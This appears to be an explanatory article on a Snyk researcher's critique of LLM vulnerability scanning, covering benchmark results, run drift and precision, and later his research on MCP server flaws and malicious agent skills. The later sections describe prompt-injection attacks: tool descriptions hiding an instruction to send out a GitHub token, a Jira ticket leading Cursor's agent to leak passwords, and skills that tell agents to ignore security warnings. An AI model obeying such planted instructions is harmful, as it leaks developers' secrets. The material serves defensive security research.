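Tal's first objection is what he calls run drift, in which running the same command on unchanged code produces a different report. An agent chooses which files to read and what to search for, and each result affects its next choice, so two runs may examine different parts of a program. LLMs also choose their words partly at random. Some services have a setting called temperature that reduces this randomness, but Tal points out that it does not make an agent read files in the same order each time. Anthropic removed the setting from the October 2026 version of its programming interface, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*.

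He suggests that teams measure drift by running a review five times on the same code and comparing the results. One measure is Jaccard similarity, the number of findings that two runs share divided by the number that appear in either. If two runs each report ten flaws and share five, they report 15 distinct flaws in total, so their similarity is 5/15, or 33%.

His second objection is that LLMs report false findings. An LLM can describe a convincing attack on code that never runs, or report a vulnerability in a library version that the project doesn't use. A developer who believes the finding may add needless code and introduce a real bug.

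Precision is the share of reported flaws that are real, and recall is the share of real flaws that a tool reports. Tal's example is a module with ten harmless lines and one similar-looking line that contains a real SQL injection, a flaw that lets user input change a database command. A scanner that flags all eleven lines has perfect recall but a precision of only 1 in 11, or 9%. A scanner that reports nothing raises no false alarms but has a recall of zero.

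F1 combines the two measures and is low if either of them is low:

```
F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
```

The scanner that flags all eleven lines has an F1 of 17%.

Tal also objects to the time and cost of LLM review. Many conventional scanners reuse their earlier analysis and check only what has changed, while an agent usually starts from scratch. He compares LLM review to "an expensive microscope, not a smoke detector" and would save it for riskier changes, such as new login code or an unfamiliar dependency.

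### Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0

*Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (Tal, Kloos and colleagues, 2026) directly measured how much results vary between repeated runs. All five authors work at Snyk. They used 10 small JavaScript applications, and their answer key was the 44 flaws that Snyk Code, the company's static analysis scanner, reported in them. They ran Snyk Code and five configurations of Anthropic's Claude five times on each application, for a total of 300 runs. Claude did 250 of these, with the same instructions each time and no access to the answer key.

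Of the 158 Claude findings that matched the key, 134 (85%) appeared in all five runs. Of the 161 that did not match, 22 (14%) appeared in all five runs and 80 (50%) appeared in one. These totals combine the five configurations, so a flaw that every configuration reported counts five times. The word after each model's name in this table is its effort setting, which affects how much it reasons before answering.

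| Configuration | Matched the key | Matched in all five runs | Outside the key | Outside, in one run only | Outside, in all five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 Medium | 25 | 25 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Opus 4.6 High | 26 | 25 | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Opus 4.7 Max | 35 | 26 | 36 | 17 | 6 |
| Sonnet 4.6 Medium | 36 | 29 | 60 | 37 | 5 |
| Sonnet 4.6 High | 36 | 29 | 54 | 25 | 5 |

Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 produced 79 of the 80 one-off reports. Opus 4.6 reported little outside the key and mostly repeated what it did report, so the main result fits some of these models much better than others.

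Opus 4.6 Medium agreed with the key more closely than Opus 4.7 Max, though it cost about 6 cents per run compared with about 36 cents. Claude's average run took between 27 and 95 seconds, depending on the configuration, compared with 15 seconds for Snyk Code.

In one application, all 25 Claude runs reported an SQL injection that was not in the key, at a point where the code inserts a user name into a database command. But the function that receives the command only prints it and returns an empty list, so there is no database to attack. Snyk Code was right not to report it, although a human reviewer might also have flagged it in case someone later connected a real database.

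In another application, a to-do list, all 25 runs reported an SQL injection in this line:

```
deleteTodo: (id) => db.prepare("DELETE FROM todos WHERE id = " + id).all(),
```

This one does reach a database. If `id` comes unchecked from a web request, an attacker could replace it with a condition that matches every item and delete the whole list. Snyk Code missed this, which Tal and colleagues call a likely gap in their product. Snyk (2026) said it was using the result to improve detection.

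The false report and the probably real one were equally repeatable, so a finding that recurs in every run may still be false. Conventional scanners can also be consistently wrong, because a scanner that misses a flaw will keep missing it until someone changes its rules.

### How the design affects the results

Snyk Code scored 100% because it supplied the answer key. Tal and colleagues acknowledge this and warn against reading the scores as accuracy. But their highlights include a "24.6-point gap" between the best Claude configuration and Snyk Code, which readers could easily mistake for a difference in quality. In his essay, Tal recommends a fairer comparison, in which engineers judge 50 findings from each tool without knowing which tool produced them. Snyk plans to add an independent answer key to a later version.

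The matching rules also exaggerate the difference in stability. A finding matches the key if it names the right type of flaw, even if it gives the wrong file or line. For flaws outside the key, a different line number makes a different finding. Suppose Claude reports the same missing limit on line 40 in one run and line 42 in the next. If that flaw is in the key, it counts as one stable finding. Otherwise, it counts as two findings that each appeared once. Tal and colleagues acknowledge that other ways of telling findings apart would change the percentages, but they do not give a count that ignores line numbers, so readers cannot tell how much of the gap comes from the matching rules.

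The scores for the best configuration, Opus 4.6 Medium, are also puzzling. It has a precision of 91.5%, a recall of 68.0% and an F1 of 75.4%, but the F1 formula gives 78.0% for that precision and recall. It matched 25 of the 44 flaws in every run, which is 57% rather than 68%.

The paper does not explain how the scores were averaged, but giving each application equal weight would account for both differences. Suppose a tool has perfect precision on two applications, with a recall of 100% on one and 20% on the other. Its F1 scores are 100% and 33%, which average 67%. Calculating F1 from the average precision and recall would instead give 75%. All five Claude configurations have a lower F1 than their listed precision and recall would produce, as expected if each application had equal weight.

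Equal weighting makes a short snippet count as much as the to-do list, the largest application in the test. Opus 4.6 High scored best on the to-do list, with an F1 of only 40.0%, and missed every path traversal flaw in the answer key. It is unclear whether those flaws were real. In the paper's printed code, the server deletes an attachment using a stored name that it keeps separately from the user's original file name. If the server generated the stored name, as upload libraries often do, a user could not make it delete a file in another folder.

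Both Sonnet configurations matched 29 flaws in all five runs, four more than Opus 4.6 Medium, but they produced at least nine times as many findings outside the key. A team with time to check false alarms might still prefer Sonnet.

### What other studies found

Other researchers have also found that results vary between runs, including for real flaws. In *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection*, Neef, Jungnickel and colleagues (2026) asked six models to find one known flaw in each of four WordPress plugins, using five prompts and repeating each test three times. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, finding the flaw in 63% of attempts, but its three runs agreed in only 75% of cases. Gemini was the most consistent at 95%, partly because it kept missing the same flaws.

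*How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) allows a comparison using Jaccard similarity, the measure Tal recommends. Qwen 3.7 Max made 52 confirmed findings in one run and 56 in another, with 36 in common, for a similarity of 50%. DeepSeek V4 Pro's similarity was 56%. The researchers had reviewed these findings and matched them between runs, so shifting line numbers are unlikely to explain the differences.

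Repeating a scan produces more findings, with diminishing returns. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) describes ten identical scans of Pillow, a Python library for handling images, with the small model GPT-5 mini. Each scan produced between 125 and 147 findings. Together they produced 243 different ones, and only 56 appeared in every scan. Three scans recovered about 76% of the total on average, and five recovered 86%. The findings had not been confirmed as flaws, so extra scans also create more to check.

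AISLE, a company with its own LLM-based scanner, tested 50 models ten times on each of 50 publicly recorded flaws for *Silent Failures in LLM Vulnerability Detection*, its paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. According to the paper, the best model would find about 27 of the flaws in a single run. Running it enough times for an 80% chance of finding at least 45 would cost $41, while a mix of cheap models could do the same for less than $1. But the researchers deliberately chose flaws that models found only some of the time, so the results cannot be used to estimate how common such flaws are.

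A later AISLE paper, *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026), tested ten small, cheap models on 95 flaws that the company's scanner had previously found in real projects. It did not select the flaws for instability. On average, one run of a model found 68% of the flaws that the same model found in four runs. Four runs of the best model found 65 flaws, while one run each of four different models would find about 68. The models did much better on JavaScript than on C, and the best of them found all 24 JavaScript flaws over four runs. The researchers helped the models by telling them which files to examine.

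VulnBench's reassuring result, that Claude reliably repeats findings that are in the answer key, may therefore not apply to larger programs. A single LLM review that reports no problems is weak evidence that the code is safe. A second review, preferably by a different model, is a cheap improvement.

Snyk's perfect score is also a poor guide to how static analysis performs in practice. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) compared general-purpose agents with specialised LLM tools and four traditional static analysis tools, using 265 known flaws. The general-purpose agents had the highest recall. On real projects they also raised fewer warnings, some of them false, while many of the other tools had high rates of false findings.

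Claude models also raised false alarms in a test that did not use Snyk's answer key. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026), which promotes its authors' own model, tested Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 on 150 labelled code samples. Both found more than 90% of the flaws, but their precision was 73% and 70% respectively. Opus 4.7 wrongly flagged 26 of the 72 harmless samples.

LLM reviewers are nevertheless finding serious flaws that people and older tools missed. By July 2026, AISLE listed 287 publicly recorded flaws that it credited to its systems, 134 of them rated high or critical. They included flaws in OpenSSL and curl, which much of the internet uses and experts had examined for years.

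Aas (2026), a co-founder of the free certificate service Let's Encrypt, wrote in July that most LLM vulnerability reports to open-source projects in 2025 had probably been poor, but that a 2026 report probably described a real bug. He recommended LLM review of all new code, ideally before it enters the project. Tal would use it more selectively. A team could follow both men's advice if it can afford to review every change this way and requires proof before a finding blocks a change.

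The VulnBench scores are also out of date as a guide to Claude. Anthropic has since released newer models, including Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Fable 5.2, although it still offers Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6. In July, GitHub (2026) announced that it would drop Opus 4.6 from Copilot on 1 September, along with Sonnet 4.6 for most users. The October results for Qwen and DeepSeek show that run drift still occurs, but teams cannot use the VulnBench figures to estimate how much to expect from a current Claude model.

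### Flaws in MCP servers

Tal has also looked for flaws in the tools that agents use, and began studying MCP servers in March 2025. These programs offer tools or data to AI agents through the Model Context Protocol. Many run on a developer's own computer, where they may have access to files, passwords and the company's internal network.

Some agent tools have the same flaws as any other program. For Snyk's *Exploiting MCP Servers Vulnerable to Command Injection*, published on 13 May 2025, Tal built an MCP server that looks up npm packages and deliberately left it open to command injection through the package name.

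*These Aren't the Tools You're Looking For* (Tal, 2025) describes tool poisoning, an attack that doesn't require faulty code. The attacker hides instructions in the description that an agent reads to learn how to use a tool. Tal built a demonstration server whose description contained an instruction to send the developer's GitHub access token to someone else.

An attacker can also exploit a combination of trustworthy tools. Tal cites an attack by the security company Zenity Labs on the AI code editor Cursor when it was connected to the task tracker Jira. A stranger submits a support ticket containing hidden instructions. When a developer asks Cursor's agent to deal with the ticket, the agent reads the instructions. Because it can also open private files and contact websites, it can leak the developer's passwords. Each tool works as intended, so scanning its code would not reveal the problem.

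Tal advises developers to check the code and tool descriptions of each MCP server they install, pin its version, and read permission requests before accepting them. He recommends scanning the descriptions with mcp-scan, which is Snyk's own tool but is free and open source. According to his GitHub profile, he also wrote ls-mcp, which lists the MCP servers set up on a computer.

He has also reported flaws in other people's servers. *CVE-2025-58337* (Chen, 2025) credits him with reporting one in the MCP server for Apache Doris, a database. Someone with a read-only account could bypass the server's read-only mode and make changes. Apache rated the flaw moderate and fixed it in version 0.6.0. Researchers then found more flaws in the server, including one that could let attackers run unintended database commands. Apache fixed that one in version 0.6.1.

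Another of his reports is less convincing. OSV's *GHSA-3ch2-jxxc-v4xf* (2025) gives a critical score of 9.3 out of 10 to a command injection flaw that Tal disclosed in an npm package for MCP servers. One of the package's tools takes a port number and inserts it into a shell command. This is unsafe, and Tal's advice to avoid the shell is sound. But the printed code requires the port to be a number, and a server that enforces this would reject text containing a second command. The advisory does not explain how an attacker would get past the check.

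### The ToxicSkills study

Agents can also load skills, which are packages of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, for doing a task. A skill has the same access to the computer as the agent that uses it. In February 2026, anyone with a week-old GitHub account could publish a skill without a security review on ClawHub, the marketplace for the AI assistant OpenClaw. Snyk compared this to the early days of npm.

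On 5 February, Snyk (2026) published ToxicSkills, a study of 3,984 skills. The sample included every skill on ClawHub and the 100 most used on another marketplace, skills.sh. Tal and five others wrote the later research version, *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues), which does not specify what each of them did.

| Result | Skills | Share of sample |
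|---|---|---|
| At least one security issue of any severity | 1,467 | 36.8% |
| At least one critical issue | 534 | 13.4% |
| Confirmed malicious | 76 | 1.9% |
| Confirmed malicious and still available at publication | 8 | 0.2% |

Snyk's headline wrongly called the 1,467 skills "malicious payloads". Many had weaknesses that an attacker might exploit, such as careless handling of passwords, and some only fetched web pages, which could contain hidden instructions. The researchers confirmed that 76 skills were malicious, about one in 50 of all those scanned. All 76 contained malicious code, and 91% also used prompt injection, for example to persuade the agent to ignore security warnings.

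In February, Snyk reported that 10.9% of ClawHub skills had passwords or other secrets written into them. The research version gives a figure of 0.7%, or 34 skills. The earlier figure is identical to the one for suspicious downloads, so it may have been a copying error.

Snyk's claims about the scanner's accuracy have a weakness similar to VulnBench's. Snyk reported that its detectors for critical issues caught 90% to 100% of the 76 confirmed malicious skills. But the researchers found those skills by checking ones the scanner had already flagged, so the 76 could not include any that it missed entirely. The detectors also flagged none of the 100 popular skills from skills.sh, which is a more useful result, although popular skills are probably easier to recognise as safe than obscure ones.

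Tal also wrote a Snyk report on one of the attacks, *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign*. An attacker had published a skill disguised as ClawHub's own tool for managing skills. ClawHub removed the original on 3 February, but a copy under a slightly different name already had nearly 100 installations.

After the February reports, ClawHub began scanning skills and blocking downloads of those it identified as malicious. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, still found five malicious skills that got through between February and May. OpenClaw deleted them and banned the accounts responsible.
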